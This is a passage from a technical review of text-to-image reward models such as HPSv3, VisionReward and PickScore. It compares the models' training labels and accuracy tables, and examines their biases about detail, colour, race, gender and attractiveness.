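Ma and colleagues also trained HPSv3's network on each of the three older datasets in turn. The network stayed the same, but the images and prompts changed along with the labels.

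| Training data | ImageReward test | PickScore test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| PickScore (Pick-a-Pic) | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Full HPSv3 mixture | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

For each of the three older datasets, the model trained on it scores highest on its test set. That model leads the next best by 6.2 points on PickScore's test set, 2.9 on ImageReward's and 1.8 on HPD v2's. This fits the earlier comparison, in which ImageReward, trained on hired annotators' labels, predicted the choices of PickScore's users poorly.

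The datasets in the table differ in their prompts, image generators, annotators and number of training pairs as well as their guidelines, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines. Any of these differences could produce an advantage of two or three points. The models trained on ImageReward's labels and on HPD v2's both score 64.4% on PickScore's test, although their annotators followed different guidelines. This suggests that the guidelines matter little, but other differences between the datasets could also have cancelled out their effect.

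The last row is even harder to interpret because its training data combines several sources. The supplement credits the gains to HPDv3, but only 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs are HPDv3's new comparisons. The rest are 250,000 from HPD v2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward and 150,000 from Midjourney users. The ImageReward portion is nearly as large as that project's whole training set. The mixture therefore includes training data from the source of each test set in the table, and no row shows the effect of HPDv3's new pairs alone.

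The table does help separate the effect of the network from the effect of the labels. Qwen2-VL is much larger than the 2023 scorers and reads the prompt and image together, yet when trained on a single older dataset, it scores about the same on that dataset's test as they did: 65.5% against 65.1% for ImageReward, 70.6% against 70.5% for PickScore, and 82.3% against 83.3% for HPS v2. This fits the earlier evidence that inconsistent labels limit accuracy on these tests and that few of the pairs require a careful check against the prompt.

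A switch to a VLM isn't enough to explain HPSv3's accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the full mixture, it scored 63.5% on HPDv3's test, 13.4 points below Qwen2-VL, but the training settings probably suited Qwen2-VL and not CLIP. HPS v2, which also uses CLIP and never trained on HPDv3's new pairs, scores 65.3% on the same test, and a CLIP model that had seen hundreds of thousands of relevant pairs should have beaten it. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL also did worse than CLIP on three of the four tests.

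### Four questions about the same pair

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, came closer to isolating the criteria. They asked the same annotators four questions about the same pair of images. Three people rated both images in every pair from 1 to 5 on each of these criteria:

- **Aesthetics** covers composition, colour, light, clarity, style and atmosphere.
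- **Detail quality** covers fine texture, blur, and distortion of faces, hands, limbs and objects.
- **Semantic alignment** covers quantities, attributes, positions, and missing or surplus content.
- **Overall assessment** combines the other three with the annotator's own preferences.

The dataset has 918,315 pairs. For each criterion, the image with the higher rating wins, and the result is averaged over the three annotators. Of the four criteria, detail quality is the closest to a measure of artifacts, though delicate hair and texture also raise the rating. Annotators get no rule for weighing the other criteria against each other when they answer the overall question.

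The model trained on these labels, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), takes a named criterion as a third input next to the prompt and image. Each criterion is a list of words, such as "quantity, attributes, position, number, location" for alignment. MPS computes how relevant each word of the prompt is to that list and hides the words that fall below a threshold. It does this inside a cross-attention layer, where each image patch assigns weights to the prompt's words:

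weights = softmax(match between patch and words + mask)

The mask is 0 for a relevant word and −∞ for a hidden one. Since e^(−∞) = 0, hidden words get no weight. For the prompt "two grey cats on a red sofa", the alignment criterion might keep "two", "grey" and "red", while the detail criterion might keep "cats" and "sofa". The same picture then gets a different score for each criterion.

Zhang and colleagues tested MPS and older scorers on 10,000 held-out pairs. Each older scorer gives an image only one score, so the researchers compared that score with all four sets of labels.

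| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| ImageReward | 67.5% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| MPS | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

The table leaves out HPS v2 because its published figures look like the result of a copying error. Its aesthetics and alignment accuracies are each exactly ten points below those of MPS, and its whole row nearly duplicates the one for HPS v1.

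ImageReward and PickScore predict aesthetics and alignment about equally well, so neither mainly measures one or the other on these pairs. Both are close to chance on detail. Low input resolution can't fully explain this, because MPS starts from the same CLIP network as PickScore and reaches 85.2%. The older scorers' labels evidently did little to train them on what these annotators meant by detail. MPS may not rely on hands and faces either. Different generators made the two images in 80% of the pairs, so recognising the generator with the finer rendering would often be enough to predict the annotators' choice.

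Zhang and colleagues conclude that the criteria aren't all strongly correlated. Their accuracy figures put limits on how closely the labels can match. The LAION predictor agrees with the aesthetics label on 82.9% of pairs and with the overall label on 62.9%. If two sets of labels were identical, any scorer would agree with both equally often, so these two must differ on at least 20% of pairs. The same subtraction, leaving ties aside, gives the following minimums:

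| Labels compared | Scorer that gives the limit | Pairs on which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics and overall | LAION predictor | at least 20% |
| Alignment and overall | CLIP | at least 19% |
| Aesthetics and alignment | CLIP | at least 15% |
| Aesthetics and detail | LAION predictor | at least 23% |
| Alignment and detail | CLIP | at least 21% |

Annotators can therefore separate the criteria to a useful degree, and their overall choice does not reduce to any one of them. The labels still overlap. The LAION predictor does not take the prompt as input, yet it picks the better-aligned image 69.4% of the time. Stronger generators tend to make images that are both prettier and more accurate, and people may also rate attractive images as better aligned than they are.

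MPS is about ten points less accurate on the overall label than on any single criterion. People seem to give more predictable answers when asked which image has better detail than when asked to weigh everything at once without a rule.

MPS scores 67.5% on ImageReward's test set, where ImageReward scores 65.1%, and 83.5% on HPD v2's, where HPS v2 scores 83.3%. ImageReward and HPS v2 were trained on labels made under the same rules as the labels in their test sets. MPS predicts both sets at least as well, although its annotators had no rule for trade-offs. Either the rules changed few of the annotators' choices, or few of the test pairs contain a conflict that a rule would settle.

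### Marking where an image goes wrong

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to point out the faulty parts of an image, which a rating for detail doesn't identify. For about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, three people per image marked spots that looked implausible and spots that didn't match the prompt, and clicked on the words in the prompt that the image misrepresented. They also rated plausibility, alignment, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5. There were 27 annotators in total, according to *ImageDoctor* (2025), a later model tested on these labels.

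The conference supplement to *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) defines artifacts to include extra, missing or distorted body parts, unless the prompt asks for them. Unlike ImageReward's fidelity scale, this definition does not mention beauty.

Annotators marked artifacts in 926 of the 995 test images and mismatches in 851. A yes-or-no label for artifacts would therefore do little to distinguish images of this generation, and the number, size and position of the artifacts matter more. The three annotators gave identical ratings about 25% of the time and were within one point of each other about 85% of the time.

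The table shows how well several models' scores correlate with the average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Model | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image network | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| PickScore | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on these ratings | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
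| Liang, He and colleagues' model | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

PickScore's correlation with plausibility is practically zero, even though the images come from the dataset used to train it. Its correlation with alignment is much higher. It also correlates more with alignment than with aesthetics, which doesn't fit well with the idea that PickScore mostly measures beauty.

However, these figures compare images across different prompts, and PickScore's training only supports comparisons between images for the same prompt. Random differences in its baseline from one prompt to another would weaken all four correlations by a similar factor, so they can't explain why only the correlation with plausibility disappears. Differences related to the prompt's subject could explain it. If prompts about people tend to get high PickScores and also produce more deformed hands, this could hide a real preference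 for plausible images within each prompt.

The data for a fairer test probably exist already. The 995 test images come from Pick-a-Pic's test set, which includes the user's choice for each pair. Someone could count how often PickScore and the user each favour the more plausible image. For pairs where one image is more plausible and the other is better aligned with the prompt, the same count would show which quality users favour when they have no rule for choosing.

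ResNet-50 takes only the image as input and barely predicts alignment, with a correlation of 0.11. But in Zhang and colleagues' data, a scorer without access to the prompt predicted alignment fairly well. Most of their pairs came from different generators, some much stronger than others, whereas Pick-a-Pic's generators are closer in quality. Alignment and appearance seem easier to separate when neither image comes from a generator that is much better at both.

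Mismatches were also harder for the model to locate than artifacts. Its predicted map of artifacts correlated at 0.56 with the annotators' map, compared with 0.21 for mismatches, and it found only about a third of the misrepresented words. Liang, He and colleagues point out that it is unclear where to mark a missing object.

A separate plausibility score can help select training images. The same researchers trained the generator Muse on images with high predicted plausibility. On 100 new prompts, people judged the new version's images more plausible than the original's in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%.

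### Sixty-one questions and a list of weights

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divided preference into much smaller parts. Annotators assessed 48,000 images, drawn equally from ImageReward's data, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2, on scales that the researchers then turned into yes-or-no questions. The model uses 61 questions: 13 on composition, 14 on quality, 25 on fidelity, 8 on safety and emotion, and 1 on alignment. Annotators agreed on 89.3% of the answers.

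VisionReward uses a VLM to answer the questions and adds up the weights of those answered "yes":

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁, where each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"

The weights are fitted to 44,000 ordinary preference pairs with the same logistic formula that other reward models use. Readers can inspect these weights to see the model's trade-offs, which they can't do with ImageReward or PickScore. On held-out questions, the VLM answered correctly 78.8% of the time for composition, 81.1% for quality, 80.9% for fidelity and 83.9% for safety. GPT-4o scored between 61.9% and 73.1%.

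Finer questions don't always separate errors from beauty. VisionReward's scale for faces runs from serious errors through normal to very beautiful, so it mixes the two, as ImageReward's fidelity scale does. The scale for hands runs from serious errors to perfect, so it measures artifacts. Only one of the 61 questions covers alignment, and its answer comes from VQAScore, an existing automatic measure of whether an image shows what a text describes. VisionReward's image labels therefore contain no human judgement of alignment.

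The weights are also hard to interpret. Xu, Huang and colleagues found that a "yes" to each question on its own was associated with human preference, but some weights came out negative when they fitted them all together, because the answers are correlated. Although they removed the negative weights during fitting, the remaining ones still depend on which questions overlap.

A later step gives a rough idea of how often the dimensions conflict. The researchers generated eight images for each of 63,165 prompts with Stable Diffusion XL, which makes about 1.77 million possible pairs. They kept a pair only if VisionReward scored one image at least as high as the other on every dimension, which left about 760,000 pairs, or 43%. If four dimensions were independent and never tied, the figure would be 12.5%, so the dimensions are either clearly related or often tied. All the images came from one generator,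 so gaps between strong and weak generators can't explain the difference. In the other 57% of pairs, each image was presumably better on at least one dimension. People might see fewer conflicts than VisionReward's scores show.

VisionReward fits its weights to 44,000 pairs, 24,000 from HPD v2 and 20,000 from ImageReward's data, so it averages over two different trade-off rules. Fitting the weights to each source separately would show whether the labels reflect different priorities. This would require few pairs, since 200 were enough for 77.6% accuracy on HPD v2's test set and 4,000 raised it only to 81.3%. However, differences in the prompts and generators could also cause the two sets of weights to differ.

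### Recovering the rules from the choices

In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) try to recover written criteria from overall choices, without separate human labels. They start from 256 preference pairs. A VLM explains why a person might have preferred the chosen image and turns its explanations into general rules. A second VLM then gives the probability that each image satisfies each rule, and the reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The fitting procedure penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. The method then generates new rules for the pairs it ranked wrongly, and repeats this for ten rounds.

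Kao and colleagues ran the procedure separately on HPDv3 and Pick-a-Pic, producing a list of rules for each. With a small VLM as judge, the HPDv3 list includes a rule, with a weight of 0.76, that favours composition and atmosphere over literal accuracy, such as object counts, when the image looks much better. A rule against leaving out requested objects to make the scene more appealing has a weight of only 0.02. The Pick-a-Pic list includes rules that put correct anatomy ahead of aesthetics (0.29) and the prompt's literal requirements ahead of generic defaults (0.30). This looks like evidence that HPDv3's annotators, who were told not to consider only the prompt, gave the prompt less weight than Pick-a-Pic's users did.

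The evidence is weaker than it looks. With a larger VLM as judge, the list learned from HPDv3 contains no rule that ranks appearance above matching the prompt, and its top rule is that an image should have detailed textures. The judge also sees one image at a time and answers yes or no, so it can't properly apply a rule about which of two images should win. A high weight on such a rule may mean only that people like impressive compositions. The 256 pairs were also chosen partly because another reward model scored one image clearly higher than the other, which probably leaves out many close conflicts.

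The rules come without human labels, so accuracy can't be reported for each criterion. Overall accuracy again depends on the source of the labels. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the rules from HPDv3 score 70.0% on HPDv3's test, and the rules from Pick-a-Pic score 66.8%. On Pick-a-Pic's test, the HPDv3 rules score 69.0% and the Pick-a-Pic rules 70.3%. These gaps of one to three points are similar to the smaller gaps in Ma and colleagues' data swap.

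Kao and colleagues also tested newer images with MMRB2, a benchmark with 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for text-to-image generation. The scorers built on CLIP and BLIP got 53% to 57% of the pairs right, HPSv3 got 59.4%, and Gemini with the Pick-a-Pic rules got 71.4%. Most of that advantage comes from Gemini itself, which got 70.8% when asked only to compare the two images.

### An experiment that would isolate the guideline

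None of these studies changes the trade-off rule while keeping everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues come closest by having the same people judge the same pairs on four criteria, but they varied the question and gave no rule for combining the answers.

A controlled experiment would begin with pairs in which one image follows the prompt better and the other is better made. A separate group of people would identify these pairs by rating alignment, artifacts and aesthetics one at a time. The researchers would recruit annotators from one source and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would get ImageReward's rule, another would get HPD v2's, and a control group would simply choose the image they prefer. All three would see the same images and prompts, use the same interface and train for the same amount of time.

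The main result would be the share of choices in each group that go to the better-aligned image. If the true shares were 60% under one rule and 50% under another, about 385 independent choices per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Choices by the same person or about the same pair aren't independent, so a real study would need more, but a few thousand per group would still be far fewer than HPDv3 contains. The study should include pairs of images showing people as well as pairs showing other subjects, because ImageReward's rule is stricter about errors in human bodies.

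The next step would be to train the same network on each group's labels, using a larger set of pairs. The resulting models should be compared on the conflict pairs alone, and with tests that keep the two images fixed and change the prompt, because ordinary preference accuracy would be a poor measure of how they differ. Suppose 20% of all pairs are conflicts and the two rules lead to different choices on 30% of those. The labels would then differ on only 6% of pairs, and a model that perfectly reproduced one group's choices would still be 94% accurate on the other's.

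If the three groups made nearly the same choices, the published guidelines would be poor evidence of what the labels contain. If the groups' choices differed but the trained models did not, the models' similarity would have to come from the network or its training. If both differed, developers could make a scorer stricter about whether images match their prompts by rewriting the instruction, without collecting new images.

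## Whether the scores penalise detail, and what else moves them

People choosing between two images may respond to things that no guideline mentions, such as how much a picture contains, how bright it is or who appears in it. Reward models can learn these preferences from the labels and may inherit others from the networks they start from. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models fine-tuned from CLIP or BLIP inherit a bias against richly detailed images. They say such a model can still improve an older generator that often fails to follow the prompt, but it pushes a strong one such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 towards sparse pictures.

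### An argument from shared information

Ba and colleagues divide the information in an image, I(v), into the part it shares with the text, I(v;t), and everything else it contains, I(v|t). They then propose that CLIP's similarity score behaves roughly like this:

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v)), where I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)

Extra content appears only in the denominator, so adding it lowers the score. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information:

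| Image | Shared with the prompt | Extra | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 1 | 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75 |
| Rich | 3.2 | 6 | 3.2 / √(4 × 9.2) = 0.53 |

The rich image shows slightly more of what the prompt asks for but scores much lower than the plain image. With 3.2 units of content shared with the prompt, it could contain only about 1.35 units of extra content before scoring below the plain image.

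The formula is an analogy and doesn't follow from the way CLIP learns. CLIP is trained to give an image's own caption a higher similarity than other captions, which doesn't make the similarity equal to a ratio of information. Ba and colleagues also assume that CLIP's encoders keep only the minimum needed to match images with captions, but in that case wallpaper that captions rarely mention should be mostly missing from the image vector, and adding it should hardly change the score. Preference training could also raise the scores of detailed images by more than any penalty inherited from CLIP lowers them.

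### Which image people would choose

To test the claim, Ba and colleagues built a dataset called Pick-High. They took 360,000 short prompts from Pick-a-Pic, had language models expand them with descriptions of style and detail, and generated one image from each expanded prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They then grouped each new image with two older ones that a Pick-a-Pic user had compared, one preferred and one rejected.

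| Scorer | Puts the user's choice above the rejected image | Puts the detailed image above the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPS v2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ICT | 64.65% | 100% |
| ICT × HP | 66.4% | 100% |

CLIP scores the detailed image above the user's choice in about half of the sets, ImageReward in slightly more than half, and HPS v2 and PickScore in about three quarters. HPS v2 and PickScore therefore don't generally penalise detailed images, but they could still underrate them relative to human preference. If people would choose the detailed image 95% of the time, PickScore's 75.4% would be too low.

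Nobody asked people whether they preferred the detailed images. The training labels give every detailed image the maximum score of 1, for both the short prompt and the expanded one, and the test counts any ranking that doesn't put that image first as an error. Experts did inspect 1,000 items, but only to check that the expanded prompt and its image kept the original idea and added nothing that conflicted with it. They found 97% of the prompts and 95% of the images acceptable. People probably would prefer most of the detailed images, since they come from a newer and stronger generator than the older pairs do. But the accuracy figures depend on how often people would prefer them, and the labels and test assume they always would.

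Ba and colleagues trained the scorers in the last two rows of the table on this data. ICT (Image-Contained-Text) is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to measure how much of the prompt an image contains. Its target for an ordinary image is the CLIP similarity divided by a threshold and capped at 1. A rejected image can't get a higher target than the preferred one. HP (High-Preference) takes only the image as input and is trained to rank the detailed image first, the user's choice second and the rejected image last. The combined score is the product of the ICT and HP scores.

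The combined score averages 88.8% over the three possible comparisons within a set, compared with 79.0% for PickScore. All of that advantage comes from comparisons whose answers the researchers assigned. On the users' own choices, the combined score is more than eight points behind PickScore, and ICT alone is ten points behind.

A result of 100% on a question of taste also suggests a shortcut. Every detailed image came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, while the Pick-a-Pic images came from older generators, so a network that recognised the source would be right every time. Recognising the source is feasible. In *Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a classifier distinguished 12 generators and a set of real images with about 90% accuracy, against 8% for guessing. *Which Model Generated This Image?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector built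 on CLIP itself that needs only a few example images from a generator.

A second experiment by Ba and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of detail, because it holds the generator fixed. They gave six generators 800 short prompts and expanded versions of the same prompts, then compared average scores. With the expanded prompts, ICT rose by between 0.010 and 0.018 on five generators and fell by 0.004 on the sixth, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The choice of generator mattered far more. With short prompts, ICT averaged 0.667 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.943 for that version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Better generators also follow prompts better, so this gap doesn't prove that ICT recognises sources. But the small changes within each generator show that added detail has little effect on ICT.

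The same experiment provides the best evidence for the original claim. Average CLIP, ImageReward, HPS v2 and PickScore scores all fell on all six generators when the prompts became more detailed. But the falls were small, with PickScore dropping by 0.02 to 0.12 points on the five newer generators. If those points are on the scale that PickScore converts into probabilities, a drop of 0.1 lowers a 50% chance of winning to 47.5%.

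All three preference-trained scores fell most on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the six generators. A weak generator may lose part of the original request among the added phrases, and its images would then deserve the lower score. Ba and colleagues reject this explanation because their expanded prompts add no irrelevant subjects, but a generator may not follow even a suitable prompt. The preference for detailed images in the first experiment therefore seems to come mostly from the newer generator, and any penalty for detail itself is slight.

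A user study with ten annotators and 300 prompts compared trained generators rather than the images in Pick-High. A fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on the HP score beat the same model without that training in 70.9% of comparisons, and one trained on ICT did so in 56.2%. People evidently liked what HP encouraged, so it is a useful training signal for this generator, regardless of how the other scorers treat detail.

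### Enrichment or departure from the prompt

Even a clear penalty for detail could be reasonable. Suppose the prompt is "two grey cats on a red sofa", and one image adds visible strands of fur, another a bookcase and a rainy window, and a third a dog asleep on the rug. The formula above counts all of these as extra information. Few people would call the fur a departure from the prompt, many would object to the dog, and whether the bookcase is acceptable depends on what the user has in mind.

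In theory, ICT doesn't penalise additions. Its score is defined as I(v;t) / I(t), which gives the plain image in the earlier example 3/4 = 0.75 and the rich one 3.2/4 = 0.80. The formula has no term for the extra content, so the dog doesn't lower the score. Ba and colleagues show examples in which ICT penalises clutter when the prompt includes a word such as "simple", but most prompts don't specify how simple or detailed the image should be.

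Other researchers also count additions against an image, as the alignment criterion behind the Multi-dimensional Preference Score does. In *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rubric for rating how well images in ImageReward's data match their text gives its top mark only to those with "no notable extras or conflicts". *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses one score for requested content that is present and another that penalises unwanted additions. Developers can then decide how heavily to penalise additions, which a single similarity score doesn't allow.

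A better test of whether the scores penalise detail would use images from one generator that all satisfy the prompt and differ only in how much detail they add beyond it. The people who wrote the prompts would choose among the images, because only they know whether they wanted an added object, such as a bookcase.

### Brightness, composition and colour

Studies of inpainting, which fills in a masked part of an image, have found that reward models also favour different visual styles. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generated 16 candidates for each masked image and prompt, scored them with each of nine reward models, and for each reward model trained the inpainting model to favour the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest. Training with HPS v2 led to bright, intricate images with vivid colours, and training with PickScore led to dimmer, simpler and more muted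 ones.

An extended version of the study, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, adds numbers. GPT-4 rated the images on three attributes after training:

| Inpainting model | Reward model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPS v2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPS v2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
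| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

On BrushNet the gaps range from about 6 to 11 points, but on FLUX.1 Fill they are about one point or less. The reward models are the same in both cases, so the size of the gaps depends on the generator and its training. The comparison also has no row for the generators before this training, so it shows that PickScore leads to dimmer images than HPS v2 does, but not that training with PickScore dims a generator's images.

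These results don't fit well with a general bias against detail. Although HPS v2 started from CLIP, BrushNet produced overly intricate pictures after training on HPS v2's rankings, and other generators add superfluous ornaments after such training. PickScore leans towards simple compositions here, but it scored the detailed images in Pick-High higher slightly more often than HPS v2 did. "Detail" probably covers several things, including fine texture, the number of objects and the polish of images from newer generators, and a scorer can respond differently to each.

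Yuan and colleagues examined whether the training labels could explain these biases. GPT-4 rated 1,000 pairs from each dataset. In HPD v2, the preferred images scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. The HPD v2 differences could explain why HPS v2 gives vivid, complex images higher scores, although strong generators may produce more of these images and win for other reasons. The Pick-a-Pic differences don't explain an opposite bias in PickScore, because labels with almost no difference between winners and losers would lead a model to ignore these attributes rather than penalise them.

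Whether a reward model's bias helps depends on the generator. In GPT-4's ratings of overall quality on the larger of two benchmarks, PickScore raised BrushNet's score from 79.4 to 82.7, while HPS v2 raised it only to 79.9. BrushNet tends towards garish colours, so it gains from PickScore, which leads to muted ones. On FLUX.1 Fill, whose images are plainer, HPS v2 did slightly better than PickScore (84.7 against 84.2). Ranking the candidates by their average position under all the reward models gave images between the two extremes.

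Claims about particular hues have less behind them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, associate HPS v2 with reddish tones, PickScore with purple and ImageReward with overexposure, without measuring how strong each tendency is. They also repeat the claim that reward models prefer smooth images with little detail, but partly on the authority of Ba and colleagues, so this adds little independent support. Their main experiment is more informative. They score each image under two versions of its prompt, one with wanted words such as "realistic" and one with unwanted words, and train on the difference:

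reward = s(image, wanted words + prompt) − s(image, unwanted words + prompt)

Any preference that depends only on the image cancels out. Training FLUX.1-dev this way with HPS v2.1 raised the share of images that human raters called excellent for realism from 8.2% to 38.9%, while the average HPS v2.1 score stayed at 0.289. Ordinary training with the same scorer raised the average score to 0.297, but the share rated excellent for realism fell to 5.3%.

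A reward model's bias towards certain colours can also conflict with the prompt. When Ba and colleagues trained their fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore, the image model's accuracy at giving single objects the requested colour fell from 80% to 74%. Training on HPS v2 instead left it at 81%.

One remedy is to make colour and brightness less useful as clues during training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of each image used to train its reward model, and adds noise. If the winning image is sometimes darkened and the losing one brightened, brightness predicts the label less well, so the model is less likely to learn to rely on it.

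### The people in the picture

*Bias at the End of the Score* tests whether scores respond to the race and gender of the people depicted. Its first experiments use noise optimisation, which keeps the generator fixed and adjusts its random starting noise step by step to raise a reward model's score. If the score measured only quality, raising it for the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital" should not change the doctor's race or gender.

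The researchers searched for noise that produced a doctor, cook or pilot of a given race and gender from such a neutral prompt. They then ran the optimisation and classified the person again by comparing the image's CLIP vector with those of photographs of people who had reported their race and gender. Of the images that began with a non-White person, 89.2% showed someone classified as White after optimisation with HPS v2, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Images that began with a White person nearly always still showed one afterwards. Optimisation with ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men.

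Some of this may be drift towards the generator's own defaults, because the starting noise was deliberately unusual. The three percentages also don't rank the models reliably, because the classifier is imperfect and each reward model had its own weight in the optimisation. But minimising the HPS v2 or ImageReward score instead moved more images towards people classified as Black, whereas drift alone would not depend on whether the score was maximised or minimised.

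Another experiment used prompts that specified a woman or man doing something ordinary, such as holding a book or eating a pizza, with no request for sexual content or exposed skin. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

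In the second set of experiments, the researchers did no optimisation and scored matched images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, though small differences such as earrings or background remained. HPS v2 and ImageReward gave White people the highest average rank and Asian people the lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". For occupations, the gap between scores for women and men tended to follow women's share of the job in the United States. The gaps were smaller when the images included a uniform or a workplace, which gave the scorer something else to match with the prompt.

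Attractiveness has a strong effect as well. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first tested people. They told 47 participants that every face was AI-generated, although half were real photographs, and asked them to rank sets of four. One version of the instruction asked about image fidelity or quality and the other about aesthetic preference. Participants then rated each face for attractiveness. Among the real photographs, which should be about equally realistic, participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher under both instructions, and more strongly under the aesthetic one (p = 0.028).

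This small test compares wordings directly, using the same pool of images in both groups. It suggests that asking for fidelity reduces the influence of looks but doesn't remove it. The test doesn't involve prompts, so it can't show how a trade-off rule affects alignment.

Mannering and colleagues edited 100 photographs of faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time by varying amounts, and scored the results against the prompt "a photo of a face". The correlation between the "attractive" edit and the score was 0.68 for HPS v2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3, 0.49 for the Multi-dimensional Preference Score and 0.30 for ImageReward. No attribute correlated more strongly with the score, except for ImageReward. Attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor, so preference training probably introduced the effect.

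ImageReward's lower correlation fits its annotators' instructions, which stress fidelity, but it also has a different backbone and different images. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each face, the correlation shrank for most models and disappeared for ImageReward. A bare prompt specifies few details to compare with the image, so appearance can affect the score more.

The effect is weaker in more typical use. On faces that five generators made from ordinary descriptive prompts, attractiveness had correlations of 0.07 to 0.35 with four of the scores. The highest corresponds to about 12% of the variation in scores. Mannering and colleagues removed most of the correlation by adding a correction proportional to a face's predicted attractiveness, which cut HPSv3's correlation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction is meant for prompts that don't mention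 looks.

### Prompts that ask for unattractive images

A prompt for an ugly image separates alignment from aesthetics, because the image that follows it best should also be less attractive. Mannering and colleagues used noise optimisation with HPS v2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Before optimisation, the images from the generator PixArt-α matched the prompt, with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps, the average was 0.87 and the images no longer matched the prompt, but the HPS v2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348.

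Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested a wider range of such requests. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite them to include qualities that annotators are usually told to mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or low clarity. Generators made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The reward models then scored both images against the rewritten prompt, and a large vision-language model judged which one matched that prompt better. Its judgements agreed well with those of humans.

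| Scorer | Picks the image that fits the prompt better |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS v1 | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| Multi-dimensional Preference Score | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which had no preference training, do best, so the low scores further down the table are unlikely to come from prompts too hard for these networks. HPSv3 has by far the largest network in the table but does worse than guessing.

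The order also fits what is known about the labels. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, so anyone who wanted a gloomy picture could choose one. An annotator who followed HPD v2's aesthetics-first rule would rank a sharp photograph above a blurred one even if the prompt asked for blur, so HPS v2.1's result may reflect the instructions given to annotators. HPSv3's agreement filter probably removed many pairs that would have shown unusual tastes.

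In nearly all of these pairs the right answer was the deliberately unattractive image, so the percentages are close to the rate at which each scorer rated that image higher. A scorer that gave dull pictures higher scores regardless of the prompt would therefore do well. Also scoring the same two images against the original caption, like the prompt swap suggested for HPS v2, would show whether a scorer does this.

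Guo and colleagues generated images of happy people, edited only the expression to show a negative emotion, and scored both versions against a prompt that asked for that emotion. For anger, BLIP gave the angry version the higher score in 96% of cases, HPS v2 in 70%, ImageReward in 55% and HPSv3 in 19%. HPSv3 also scored the happy version higher in most cases when the prompt asked for fear or sadness.

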